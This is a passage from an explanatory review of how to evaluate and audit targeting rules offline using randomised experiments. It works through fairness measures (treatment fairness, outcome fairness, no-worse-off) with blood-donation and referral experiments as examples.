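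A separate test used learning algorithms and data from 3 to 18 May 2009. One algorithm showed everyone the article with the highest estimated click rate. Another did the same within each of 18 user clusters based on age and gender. Each served about 2 million live views a day.

Yahoo's unrecorded business rules also affected the live click rates in this test. For instance, a rule could force an article onto the page during a certain period, which replay could not reproduce. The researchers' analysis suggested that the business rules multiplied every algorithm's click rate by about the same factor on a given day, but that this factor changed from day to day. They therefore divided each algorithm's offline click rate by its live click rate. If business rules cut all live click rates by 10% one day, and replay is otherwise accurate, this ratio should be about 1.11 for both algorithms.

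Over the 16 days, a regression between the two algorithms' ratios had a slope of 1.019, close to the 1 expected if the ratios were equal, and a typical scatter of 0.056 around the line. A more personalised algorithm, tested over 18 days in May and June 2010, agreed less closely with the simple one, with a slope of 1.113 and a scatter of 0.075.

These results are good evidence that replay can compare algorithms on a busy commercial site. They are less direct evidence that it can audit fairness, because the researchers compared algorithms rather than groups of visitors. Dividing offline rates by live rates also removes any error that the algorithms share. If the business rules had promoted articles that appealed mainly to men, replay could have misjudged the gap between men and women while still ranking the algorithms correctly.

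### Rules trained on the same experiment

Randomised experiments are expensive, so developers often want to use one experiment both to train a rule and to evaluate it. The simplest safe method is sample splitting, the division into training and test data described earlier. However, if developers train on 70% of the participants, only 30% are left for the evaluation.

Cross-fitting, introduced earlier as cross-validation, uses all the participants for both training and testing. With the data split into five equal parts, for example, the analyst trains five rules, each on a different four parts, tests each rule on the part left out, and averages the five estimates. Each participant helps to train four rules and to test the one trained without their data.

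The five estimates are not independent, because their training sets overlap. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* derives a variance formula that accounts for this. With K parts, the variance is that of an estimate from one part minus (K − 1)/K times the expected variance between the K estimates. *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects" (2025)* notes that this implies cross-fitting helps most when the result would otherwise depend heavily on which split the analyst drew. In simulations by Imai and Li with 100 to 2,000 people, 95% intervals for cross-fitted estimates contained the true value between 93% and 99% of the time.

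Imai and Li also tried both methods on data from 1,911 pupils in a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned kindergarten children to small or regular classes. They trained rules to pick the 20% of pupils who should get a small class, and estimated how much these rules would raise later test scores compared with picking 20% at random. With a causal forest, a method that averages many decision trees, the estimated gain in writing scores was 2.98 points (standard error 1.18) using a single split and 1.90 points (standard error 0.64) using cross-fitting. But with the LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, the standard error was slightly higher with cross-fitting (1.34) than with a single split (1.19).

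The greater difficulty for an auditor, as noted earlier, is that a cross-fitted estimate does not evaluate any single rule. If three of the five rules favour women and two favour men, the averages could look even although every rule favours one sex. The organisation will also deploy only one rule, probably a sixth that it trains on all the data. Cross-fitting therefore suits choosing between learning algorithms, but an audit of a particular rule needs records that were not used to train it.

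*The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation* (Jia, 2024) describes a method that avoids this choice. It uses the whole sample both to learn a rule and to estimate the average outcome if the organisation deployed that rule, and it is more data-efficient than sample splitting. The method requires a learning algorithm that changes the rule less and less as data accumulate.

Some experiments also change their assignment probabilities as they run, giving more people whichever treatment seems to be working. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, explain that standard estimators can then be biased and that ordinary confidence intervals can miss the true value too often. They estimate how much the best rule of a given kind would improve on a baseline, such as treating nobody. Their method repeatedly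 trains a rule on the participants so far and tests it on the next one. In training, it gives less weight to later participants, because by then the experiment may rarely assign some treatments.

Previous methods for fixed rules typically required that the probability of each treatment fall no faster than one over the square root of the number of participants, which is 1% by the 10,000th participant. The new method allows it to fall almost as fast as one over the number of participants, which is 0.01% at the same point. When Whitehouse and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on job assistance for refugees in Jordan, their estimates were generally more cautious than the original ones, but they still found that tailoring the help to the person improved employment among Syrian refugees.

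### Reusing an old experiment or running a new trial

An organisation could also evaluate a rule by running a new trial of it. Half of the participants would get whatever the rule chose for them, and the other half would get the treatment at random, at the same overall rate. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, such a trial is less precise than replaying the rule over old records.

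The result concerns the gain from using the rule instead of treating the same share of people at random. It assumes that both designs have the same number of participants, split equally between their arms. It also assumes that the rule is right on average, meaning that with treatment, the people it selects would do at least as well as those it leaves out, and without treatment, the people it leaves out would do at least as well as those it selects. Finally, it assumes that the analyst has centred the outcomes on zero, both among the people the rule treats and among those it does not.

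Suppose there are 1,000 people, half of whom will donate whatever the bank does, and a rule that texts half of the donors and half of the others. The true gain from the rule is zero. The formulas in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* give a standard error for the estimated gain of about 1.6 percentage points if the bank reuses an old coin-toss experiment and 3.2 points if it runs a new trial. The new trial would need four times as many people to be equally precise. In the old experiment, all 1,000 people provide information about both the rule and the random alternative, while in the new trial 500 people provide information about each.

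Part of this advantage comes from the usual way of analysing the new trial. The rule and the random alternative often make the same decision about a person, and Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that such a person's outcome adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. Jeunen's estimator weights each person's outcome by the difference between the two rules' probabilities of making the decision that the person received, divided by the overall probability of that decision in the trial. With a suitable constant subtracted from the outcomes, the estimator is never less precise than comparing the averages of the two halves, and it is more precise whenever the rules overlap and the outcomes still vary where they do. In the example, it reduces the new trial's standard error from 3.2 points to 1.8, which is only slightly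 worse than reuse.

Trial design is also improving. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) uses predictions from past data to decide which actions a new experiment should sample.

For some quantities, however, a live run of the rule is more precise per participant than a mock experiment. If the bank only wants to know the donation rate among women under a rule, it could apply the rule to 1,000 women and learn from all of them, whereas a mock experiment with 1,000 women would have only about 500 matches. Many fairness measures are ratios of such rates, so a live run would usually measure them more precisely too. But it would expose people to a rule that might be unfair, and the bank would need another run for each further rule it wanted to test.

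## Measuring fairness between groups

A mock experiment produces an average outcome for each group under a rule. To judge whether the rule is fair, an auditor also needs a way to compare the groups. Enouen and colleagues propose three measures: treatment fairness, outcome fairness and no-worse-off.

Suppose the blood bank has 2,000 women and 2,000 men on its list and tossed a fair coin to decide whom to text. It now wants to evaluate a rule, D, that would text 1,000 of the women and 800 of the men. These are the donations in the experiment, with invented figures that leave sampling error aside:

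| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by D, got a text | 100 of 500 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Selected by D, got no text | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Left out by D, got a text | 50 of 500 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Left out by D, got no text | 30 of 500 (6%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

### Treatment fairness and outcome fairness

Treatment fairness (TF) compares how often a rule treats each group:

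TF(D) = P(D(X) = 1 | S = 0) / P(D(X) = 1 | S = 1).

With women as group 0, the ratio is 50% ÷ 40%, or 125%. Enouen and colleagues replace any ratio above 100% with its reciprocal, so the score is 80%. A score of 100% means equal rates, and they take their warning threshold from the 80% rule of thumb, also called the four-fifths rule.

As noted earlier, the bank can calculate TF without an experiment, by running D over its list.

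Outcome fairness (OF) is the same kind of ratio for the average outcome among the people a rule treats:

OF(D) = E[Y1 | D(X) = 1, S = 0] / E[Y1 | D(X) = 1, S = 1].

Here it is 20% ÷ 30%, or 67%. Unlike TF, OF requires the experiment, because the bank's ordinary records are confounded.

Turning ratios upside down discards the information about which group is ahead. In the example, women are ahead on treatment and men are ahead on outcomes, but the scores are simply 80% and 67%. A rule that texted 40% of women and 50% of men, with the same success rates, would get the same two scores. (In small samples, inversion also biases the scores.)

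The direction of a gap matters for working out why it exists. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) study decision-makers who approve everyone whose estimated chance of success is above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. They prove that if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate among those approved, it faced a higher cut-off. Men meet both conditions in the example, because D texts fewer of them and the ones it texts donate more often. If D texted more men than women, men would have the higher rate of both approval and success, and the test would be inconclusive.

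The proof assumes that as the estimated chance of success rises, the share of people from a given group either rises or falls steadily. Gaebler and Goel found that this was approximately true in data on lending, law students, bail and police searches. Their test would not suit a bank that chose people by how much a text would change their chance of donating, rather than by how likely they were to donate.

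The group that receives more texts may not be better off. Enouen and colleagues point out that a text brings both the chance of a coupon and the burden of giving blood. An auditor should therefore report each group's rates alongside any ratio.

### Gain from treatment

OF can be low even when the treatment works equally well for both groups. Among the people D selects, 20% of men and 10% of women donated without a text. The text added 10 percentage points in both groups, so it caused none of the gap in donation rates.

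Such gaps can arise even if a decision-maker applies the same standard to everybody. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, compared with 64% in the other, because the first group's borrowers are further above the cut-off on average. OF would be 90% even though both groups face the same cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can mislead researchers in practice as well as in theory. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because the success rates really do differ.

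An auditor can instead compare each group's gain from treatment:

Gain(s) = E[Y1 − Y0 | D(X) = 1, S = s].

To estimate it, the auditor subtracts the donation rate among people D selects who got no text from the rate among those D selects who did. The selected people who got no text are outside the matched subset, but serve here as the comparison group. The result is 20% − 10% for women and 30% − 20% for men, or 10 percentage points each. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) defines "benefit" as the expected gain of people with given features, and compares average benefit between groups.

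Gains that are equal in percentage points may be unequal in proportion. The text doubled the donation rate among selected women but raised it by half among selected men. A randomised experiment identifies both kinds of gain for each group, as Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. A proportional gain requires an untreated rate above zero. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's is safer than dividing them, because a ratio stops making sense if either gain is zero or negative.

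Persson and colleagues also warn against estimating each group's average gain by predicting every person's gain with a machine-learning model and averaging the predictions. They trained several common models on a simulated experiment with 150 people in one group and 100 in the other. The averages were wrong for both groups, even though the models had group membership as an input. Training fits such models to the whole sample, so their errors don't necessarily cancel out within each group.

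The shortcut of averaging predicted gains can fail for proportional gains even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose a text raises the donation rate from 5% to 20% for half of the selected women and from 15% to 20% for the other half. The rates rise by factors of 4 and 1.33, which average 2.67. But the rate for all the selected women rises from 10% to 20%, a factor of 2. Directly comparing the treated and untreated people in each group avoids both errors.

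### No-worse-off

The purpose of the no-worse-off measure (NWO) is to separate harm done by an algorithm from inequality that already existed. It divides the OF of the rule under evaluation, D_B, by the OF of a benchmark rule, D_A, and caps the result:

NWO(D_B, D_A) = min{ OF(D_B) / OF(D_A), 100% }.

Suppose the benchmark is to text everybody. Of the 1,000 women who got a text in the experiment, 150 donated, and of the 1,000 men, 210 did. The benchmark's OF is 15% ÷ 21%, or 71%, and D's NWO is 67% ÷ 71%, or 93%. Among people who get a text, the ratio of women's donation rate to men's is slightly further from equal under D than it would be if everybody got one.

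OF does not show which group has the higher success rate, so NWO does not either. For example, if women's success rate was 80% of men's under the benchmark and men's was 80% of women's under the new rule, the new rule would score 100% even though it reversed the gap.

Enouen and colleagues' main example of a benchmark is treating nobody. They ask how many citizens would donate blood if the bank reminded none of them, and suggest that this baseline could count as fair because it is the natural state of the world. However, their formula does not work for this benchmark, because OF is an average over treated people and the benchmark treats none.

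The solution is to use the outcomes of whole groups, including the people whom the rule leaves out. For each rule, the auditor calculates

W(D) = E[Y_D | S = 0] / E[Y_D | S = 1],

inverts it if necessary, and puts it in the NWO formula in place of OF. If the bank texted nobody, everyone's outcome would be Y0. Among people who got no text in the experiment, 80 of 1,000 women (8%) and 140 of 1,000 men (14%) donated, so W is 57%. For D, the matched subset contains 1,000 women with 130 donations (13%) and 1,000 men with 180 (18%), so W is 72%. D therefore scores 100% against texting nobody. Its OF of 67% looked like a failure, but D actually narrows an existing gap. The gap in percentage points also falls, from 6 to 5, because D texts more women than men.

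This repair matches Enouen and colleagues' description of their college admissions example, which compares each group's graduation rate under an admissions rule with its rate if the college did not exist. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make a more general case for measuring outcomes over whole groups. They object that fairness measures usually consider only how an algorithm treats people, even though unequal treatment might compensate for inequality elsewhere. They would judge an algorithm by its causal effect on inequality in the full population, and they suggest several measures of it, including the difference between two groups' average outcomes.

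The two versions of NWO can give different scores even when both are defined. D scored 93% in the original version against the benchmark of texting everybody. With whole-group outcomes, the benchmark's ratio is still 71% because everyone is treated. D's ratio is 72%, so D scores 100%.

Despite the name, neither version shows that a group is no worse off. Suppose a rule reduced the donation rate from 8% to 7% among women and from 14% to 10% among men. The ratio would rise from 57% to 70%, and the rule would score 100% although both groups had done worse. An auditor should also compare each group's rate under the rule with its own baseline. Under D, the rate rises from 8% to 13% among women and from 14% to 18% among men, so neither group is worse off on average.

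Enouen and colleagues acknowledge that NWO offers no guarantee to any one person, so individuals may still lose. They also warn that averages can hide discrimination within a group, which in the bank's case might affect older women.

The score also depends on which population the auditor chooses. In the college example, Enouen and colleagues consider rejected applicants, who may not represent everyone who could have applied. If the benchmark is to admit nobody, any admissions rule would score 100% when the auditor counts only the people it rejects, because they would have the same outcome under the benchmark.

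The choice of outcome needs similar care. Enouen and colleagues count graduation as success, but note that this could hide a more nuanced result. For example, two groups might graduate at the same rate while one leaves with much more debt.

### Why equal treatment and equal outcomes conflict

*What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) uses a medical example to illustrate the basic conflict between equal treatment and equal health. If a treatment cures one group more often than another, giving it to both groups at the same rate will produce unequal health. Equalising health would require treating the groups at different rates.

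A conflict can also arise when groups respond equally to an intervention but have different outcome rates without it, as in the blood bank's experiment. A text raises the donation rate by 7 points in each group, from 8% to 15% among women and from 14% to 21% among men. If the bank chose recipients at random within each group, it could equalise the donation rates only by texting a share of women 86 percentage points higher than the share of men, for instance 86% of women and no men.

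A rule that uses people's features can also vary whom it treats within each group. The bank could get perfect scores on both TF and OF by keeping D's choices for women and texting 1,000 men, one third from those D selects and two thirds from those it leaves out. The success rate among these men would be (30% + 15% + 15%) ÷ 3 = 20%, the same as for women. But the bank would be passing over keen men to make the averages match, and the 1,000 texts would lead to only about 67 extra donations from men, compared with 80 from the 800 texts that D would send them. Enouen and colleagues varied only the cut-off scores for men and women, and found no rule with perfect scores on both measures in the real data.

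If D ignores gender, the bank's new rule would also treat men and women with otherwise identical records differently. This would violate action fairness, which *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as giving people who differ only in their group the same chance of treatment.

Action fairness differs from TF, which compares overall rates. Plecko and Bareinboim describe an imaginary cancer clinic that operates on every patient whose illness is above a certain severity. The clinic treats equally ill men and women alike, so its rule has action fairness. But 75% of the men and 25% of the women are ill enough to qualify, so the TF is 33%.

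Bian and colleagues define outcome fairness in a similar way. Under their definition, men and women with the same features must have the same expected outcome, counting both those the rule treats and those it does not. To see when a rule can satisfy both definitions, take everyone with the same features, and suppose the rule treats each of them with probability q. Let G1 be the gap between women's and men's average outcomes with treatment, and G0 the gap without it. Under the rule, the gap is

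q · G1 + (1 − q) · G0.

This is a weighted average of the two gaps, so it can be zero only if G1 and G0 have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. Bian and colleagues prove that both kinds of fairness are achievable together if and only if this condition holds for every combination of features. For example, if women were 4 points behind men without a text and 2 points ahead with one, the bank would have to text exactly two thirds of each group, chosen by lottery. There is seldom reason to expect a treatment to reverse a group's disadvantage, let alone for every combination of features.

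Equal outcomes are easier to achieve when action fairness is not required. For instance, they are possible whenever treated people in the worse-off group do at least as well as untreated people in the better-off group. Comparing the groups as a whole, the blood bank narrowly meets this condition, since 15% of women donate with a text and 14% of men donate without one. If texts raised women's rate only to 13%, the bank could not close the gap even by texting every woman and no men.

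Organisations therefore often have to choose. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, consider equal treatment appropriate when the goal is equal access to a benefit, and note that the law often requires it. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that makes health calls to mothers, chose equal outcomes. According to *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026), it prioritises mothers who were less engaged, so that engagement will be equal across demographic groups after the calls. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) describes another option, which is to aim for the best possible result for whichever group does worst. This aim avoids rewarding a rule that achieves equality by making everyone worse off.

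Equal treatment is easy if an organisation can treat everybody. When Bian and colleagues analysed 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, the best rule was to admit them all, which treats everyone equally. To have a trade-off to study, they had to cap admissions at 179, the number the programme had actually admitted.

For cases with a trade-off, they developed a method that looks for a compromise. It first finds the rules that no alternative can beat on one kind of fairness without doing worse on the other. From these, it picks the rule with the highest value to the organisation. They tried it on the records of 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, 28% of them women, where the decision was whether to class a customer as high-risk or low-risk:

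| Aim of the rule | Value to insurer | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value only | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Value and equal treatment | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Value and equal outcomes | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Bian and colleagues' compromise | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Each unfairness score is the average squared gap between men and women whose other features are the same. For a rule without a lottery, an action score of 0.33 means that changing only the gender on the record would change the risk class of 33% of customers. Eliminating the difference in risk class reduced but did not close the gap in outcomes. The compromise removed most of both kinds of unfairness, at some cost to the insurer.

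These data are observational and nobody assigned risk classes at random, so the estimates are vulnerable to confounding. The records also contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula that included the customer's gender. This built part of the outcome gap into the data. The formula had no term for the risk class, so a customer's class could affect the insurer's simulated revenue only through the customer's claims. The results illustrate the trade-off but are not good evidence of how Belgian insurers treat men and women.

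## The blood-donation and referral study

Unlike the Belgian insurance records, Enouen and colleagues' data came from two experiments in which organisations had assigned a treatment at random. The blood bank ran one, and Collage.com, an American online retailer that prints customers' photos on blankets, books and canvases, ran the other. For each experiment, the researchers built rules for choosing whom to contact and measured the rules' fairness and economic value. They also tried two ways of making the blood bank's rules fairer.

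### The blood bank's messages

*Mobile Messaging for Offline Group Formation in Prosocial Activities* (Sun, Gao and Jin, 2015) describes an experiment that is almost certainly the source of the blood data. The two studies have an author in common, and both involve a Chinese blood bank and a grocery coupon. The bank serves a city of more than 8 million people. It selected 80,000 donors who had given blood in the previous 25 months but not in the last six, and randomly divided them into seven groups. Six groups received different text messages, and the bank counted donations over 15 days from late December 2014.

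| Message | People | Donors | Donation rate | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 99 | 0.71% | 64% |
| Reminder only | 11,000 | 108 | 0.98% | 102% |
| Reminder and coupon | 11,000 | 120 | 1.09% | 81% |
| Reminder and request to bring a friend | 11,000 | 95 | 0.86% | 59% |
| Coupon and request to bring a friend | 11,000 | 122 | 1.11% | 76% |
| Coupon only for those who donate with a friend | 11,000 | 129 | 1.17% | 89% |
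| Coupon, request to bring a friend and small gift for groups | 11,000 | 124 | 1.13% | 56% |

The last column follows from the percentages of men among the recipients and among the donors, which Sun and colleagues report.

Enouen and colleagues had data on 60,000 people and describe the treatment as an invitation to donate in exchange for a coupon. They do not say which groups they used, but the group that got no message and the four groups offered a coupon add up to 58,000. The donation rate they report for people who got no message, 0.69%, also fits. If they used these groups, the bank texted 44,000 of the 58,000 people, so the assignment probability was about 76%, not 50%.

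In that case, outcome fairness needs no weights. The overall donation rate and the economic value under a rule do need them, because both combine data on texted and untexted people.

Enouen and colleagues do not mention weights, but one of their results suggests that they made some such correction. In the four coupon groups together, 1.13% of people donated, so a rule of texting a random half of the list should score 0.92%, halfway between 0.71% and 1.13%. They report exactly 0.92% for random messaging, whereas the unweighted average would be 1.02%. The match is not conclusive, because they do not report how many people would be texted under each rule, and a rule of texting a random quarter of the list would also score 0.92% without weights.

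Combining the four groups also makes the treatment a mixture of four offers. Three of the messages encouraged people to bring a friend, and when people had to bring one to get the coupon, 11% of donors came with a friend who also gave blood. If the friend was also on the bank's list, one person's text affected another person's outcome, which violates an assumption of the method.

In practice, the bank gave all donors the same rewards, including those who had received no message, because nurses could not easily treat two people on the same bloodmobile differently. The experiment therefore randomised what people were told about the coupon, not whether they could get it.

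### Collage.com's referral offer

Collage.com emailed some of its customers to offer a scrapbooking gift for every friend they referred. The data cover 100,000 customers and 10 features of each, including gender, age and purchase history. The company valued a referral at about $3.93 without a gift offer and $3.72 with one.

The original arms of this experiment are harder to identify. *Does Care Lead to Share?* (Jung, Bapna and colleagues, 2016) reports a Collage.com experiment with 100,000 customers, but its arms do not match. Every customer received an email about the same 70% discount, and only the wording varied. Three groups had about 28,000 people each, and the fourth had 9,186. Referral rates ranged from 0.45% to 0.96% across the groups, compared with the 3.31% that Enouen and colleagues report for customers who received no offer. *Words Matter! Toward a Prosocial Call-to-Action for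 Online Referral* (Jung, Bapna and colleagues, 2020) covers two experiments of this size, and the second may be the source.

The assignment probabilities for the referral data are therefore uncertain. This affects the referral rates and dollar values, but not the fairness scores, because Enouen and colleagues calculated only treatment fairness for Collage.com. They considered outcome fairness less meaningful here because the "exploited" person is the friend, not the customer who gets the email.

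### Rules built from two outcome models

To build a rule, Enouen and colleagues trained one model on people who had received the message and a second on people who had not. For Mei, the first model predicts her chance of donating if the bank texts her, and the second predicts her chance if it does not. The difference is her predicted gain. Under such a rule, the bank texts everyone whose predicted gain is above some threshold. Because the bank assigned messages at random, the two models were trained on comparable groups.

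The prices in the study determine how much a text must raise someone's chance of donating to be worth sending. Enouen and colleagues valued 200 ml of blood at 220 RMB, a coupon at about 40 RMB and a text at 1 RMB. Their figures for people who got no text imply that an average donation was worth about 370 RMB. If the models give Mei a 1.4% chance of donating with a text and 0.8% without, the text would bring in 0.6% × 370, or about 2.2 RMB of blood. It would cost 1 RMB to send and 1.4% × 40, or about 0.6 RMB, in coupons, leaving a profit of about 0.7 RMB. If her chance with a text were only 1.1%, the bank would lose about 0.3 RMB.

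The researchers tried several kinds of model, including random forests, boosted trees and a deep neural network. None predicted donations very accurately. Among people who had been texted, the models ranked a donor above a non-donor between 66% and 72% of the time. Among people who had not been texted, they did so only 54% to 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The predicted gain from texting someone is the difference between the predictions of two models, one for each group, so it is affected by the errors of both.

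### What the learned rules achieved

These are the results for blood donation, with fairness scores in per cent:

| Rule | Donation rate | Value per person (RMB) | Gender TF | Age TF | Gender OF | Age OF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text nobody | 0.69% | 2.57 ± 0.33 | – | – | – | – |
| Text at random | 0.92% | 2.74 ± 0.45 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Support vector machine | 1.03% | 2.69 ± 0.29 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
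| Random forest | 1.12% | 2.88 ± 0.23 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Boosted trees | 1.03% | 2.90 ± 0.37 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| Neural network | 1.04% | 2.97 ± 0.40 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Additive model | 1.09% | 3.07 ± 0.57 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Additive model with pairs | 1.09% | 3.09 ± 0.38 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 64.5 | 58.0 |

Every learned rule passed the four-fifths rule on treatment fairness and failed it on outcome fairness. Random selection also failed on outcome fairness for gender, scoring only 62.8%, even though it cannot favour keen men over keen women. This suggests that the algorithms were not to blame. Among the learned rules, only the neural network scored lower than random selection for gender, and only by 0.8 points. With random messaging as the benchmark, the neural network's no-worse-off score is 99% and the other learned rules score 100%.

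In the original experiment, the gap existed even among people who received no text from the bank. In that group, 0.53% of women and 0.83% of men donated, so women's rate was 64% of men's. In the four coupon groups, the rates were 0.94% for women and 1.25% for men, so the texts raised the rate by about 0.4 percentage points for both. By the gain measure, the texts seem to have worked about equally well for men and women, but this comparison is rough because the group with no text included only 29 female donors.

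Enouen and colleagues attribute the gap to men being more likely to donate when offered a coupon, but men were also more likely to donate without the offer. They also describe the pattern as evidence of "dataset bias", because it appeared with every type of model. That term could suggest faulty records, but the records may well be accurate in showing that men on the list gave blood more often during those two weeks.

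The donation rates are a poor measure of how well the rules chose people, because texting everybody would have produced a rate of about 1.13%, slightly higher than under any of the learned rules. Economic value is a fairer comparison because it includes the cost of messages. At the study's prices, texting everybody would be worth about 2.7 RMB per person, so a rule worth 3.09 RMB would be an improvement if the estimate were reliable.

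At Collage.com, 3.31% of customers made a referral with no offer, 3.47% with random offers, and between 3.45% and 3.54% under the learned rules. The value per customer was about 26 cents with no offer and 25 to 28 cents under the rules, with margins of 4 to 6 cents on most of these figures. Treatment fairness for gender varied much more, from 98.3% for the random forest to 71.6% for boosted trees and 66.1% for the neural network. The neural network's referral rate was slightly below that of random offers, so its unequal treatment of men and women had no visible benefit.

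### Separate thresholds for men and women

The first repair was to give men and women different thresholds. Enouen and colleagues plotted the treatment fairness, outcome fairness and economic value from their mock experiments as a three-dimensional surface. The surface is roughly triangular, with a ridge along which economic value stays about the same while one kind of fairness improves and the other gets worse.

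The trade-off arises because, among the people selected for a text, men donate more often than women. If the bank lowers the threshold for men, it adds men with smaller predicted gains, who also tend to donate less often. This brings men's success rate down towards women's. Raising the threshold for women increases their success rate. Both changes improve outcome fairness, but they also mean texting a larger share of men than of women.

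Enouen and colleagues then picked the best thresholds for each aim and tested them on records they had set aside:

| Aim of the thresholds | Value per person (RMB) | Gender TF | Gender OF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 2.91 ± 0.14 | 92.0% | 55.2% |
| Highest economic value | 3.17 ± 0.31 | 33.7% | 70.7% |
| Highest treatment fairness | 2.93 ± 0.09 | 98.1% | 58.8% |
| Highest outcome fairness | 2.95 ± 0.15 | 54.6% | 76.9% |

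Outcome fairness stayed below 80% even with the thresholds chosen to improve it, and one group received texts at little more than half the rate of the other. With the thresholds that had the highest economic value, one group received texts at a third of the other's rate. An organisation that only maximised value could create this gap without intending to favour either sex.

Testing on separate records guarded against thresholds that looked good only by luck. But those records came from people in the same experiment, so the test does not show how the thresholds would perform in a later campaign.

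### An interpretable copy of the neural network

The second repair changes the model's predictions instead of its thresholds. It starts with a copy of the neural network that people can inspect, called a generalised additive model. The copy calculates each prediction as a sum of separate terms:

prediction = Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each term in the first sum depends on one feature, such as the time since a person last gave blood, and an auditor can draw it as a curve. Each term in the second sum depends on a pair of features, such as gender and weight, and the auditor can draw it as a coloured grid. In this study, every term was a small neural network.

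With 34 features there are 561 possible pairs, too many to fit and inspect. Enouen and colleagues kept only the most important, which they found with a method called Archipelago. It compares the original network's predictions with neither feature changed, with only the first changed, with only the second changed, and with both changed. Suppose the network predicts a 1.0% chance of donating for a light woman, 1.2% for a heavy woman and 1.3% for a light man. If it predicts 1.5% for a heavy man, the effects of weight and gender add up, and the copy needs no term for the pair. If it predicts 1.9%, the extra 0.4 percentage points come from the combination. Archipelago ranks the pairs by a scaled and squared version of this remainder.

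The copy's single-feature terms accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding the feature pairs raised this to 98.5%. Time since the last donation accounted for 46%, and the number of past donations for another 15%.

Enouen and colleagues also trained a second additive model to predict people's actual donations. They trained both models on a small "auditing" dataset, to simulate what an outside auditor might have. Differences between the two models suggest where the neural network departed from the evidence. The network exaggerated some effects where data were scarce, such as among people over 40 or with more than three donations. It also gave the combination of gender and weight a larger role than the second model did, but that difference may partly reflect the small dataset. When only about one person in a hundred donates, a small sample contains little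 information about how two features combine.

To make the network fairer, the researchers subtracted the copy's term for gender and weight from the network's predictions, in steps of 20%. Hiding gender from the network during training might not work as well, because the network could use weight as a proxy for it. If gender is included in training, the copy can isolate its effect and the analyst can remove it.

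Completely removing the term raised treatment fairness for gender from 92.4% to 98.6% and outcome fairness from 57.4% to 59.7%. The economic value stayed at 2.98 RMB. Replacing the term with the second model's version gave almost the same result. For age, full removal raised treatment fairness from 85.0% to 94.6% and outcome fairness from 61.5% to 65.6%. But removing only 80% of the age terms had given higher treatment fairness, 98.4%, so removing the rest probably overcorrected.

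The thresholds chosen for treatment fairness produced similar scores for gender without needing a copy. But they require the bank to apply different standards to men and women, which violates action fairness. Removing the term avoids this to the extent that the copy has captured the network's use of gender.

Removing the terms for a sensitive attribute can also harm outcomes. Enouen and colleagues tested removal on simulated data with 12 features, where they knew the true effect of treatment on each person. Four features were sensitive attributes that did not affect the outcome, although some were correlated with features that did. When they removed the terms for one of these correlated attributes, treatment became more equal, but outcome fairness fell below 80% and the error in the estimated treatment effects became four to thirteen times as large. Other organisations should therefore not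 expect the small improvement in outcome fairness found at the blood bank.

### Which results are reliable

The study does not show that any learned rule was worth more than random messaging. The best rule had an economic value of 3.09 ± 0.38 RMB (2.71 to 3.47), and random messaging ranged from 2.29 to 3.19 RMB. Enouen and colleagues do not say whether the ± figures are standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals, but the ranges overlap widely whichever they are.

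Overlap between the ranges does not prove that the rules were equally valuable either. Estimates for rules that often make the same decision share much of their noise, so estimating the difference between two rules directly would have been more informative than reporting separate ranges. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*, recommend randomising the marketing action itself, as the blood bank did, and accounting for customers whom two rules treat identically.

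The wide margins of error also weaken the finding that fairness cost nothing. The economic value barely changed as treatment fairness improved, but a loss of 0.1 RMB per person would be hard to detect. Across 400,000 past donors, roughly the number the bank had, that loss would total 40,000 RMB per campaign.

Outcome fairness is even less certain. The neural network's score for gender was 62.0% in the main results, 57.4% before the gender term was removed and 55.2% before the thresholds were changed. Enouen and colleagues do not explain the differences, which may come from retraining the network or testing it on different people. They are larger than the 2.3-point improvement credited to removing the gender term. The four coupon groups contained 163 female donors in total, so if the data came from those groups, a 2.3-point improvement corresponds to at most seven more female donors.

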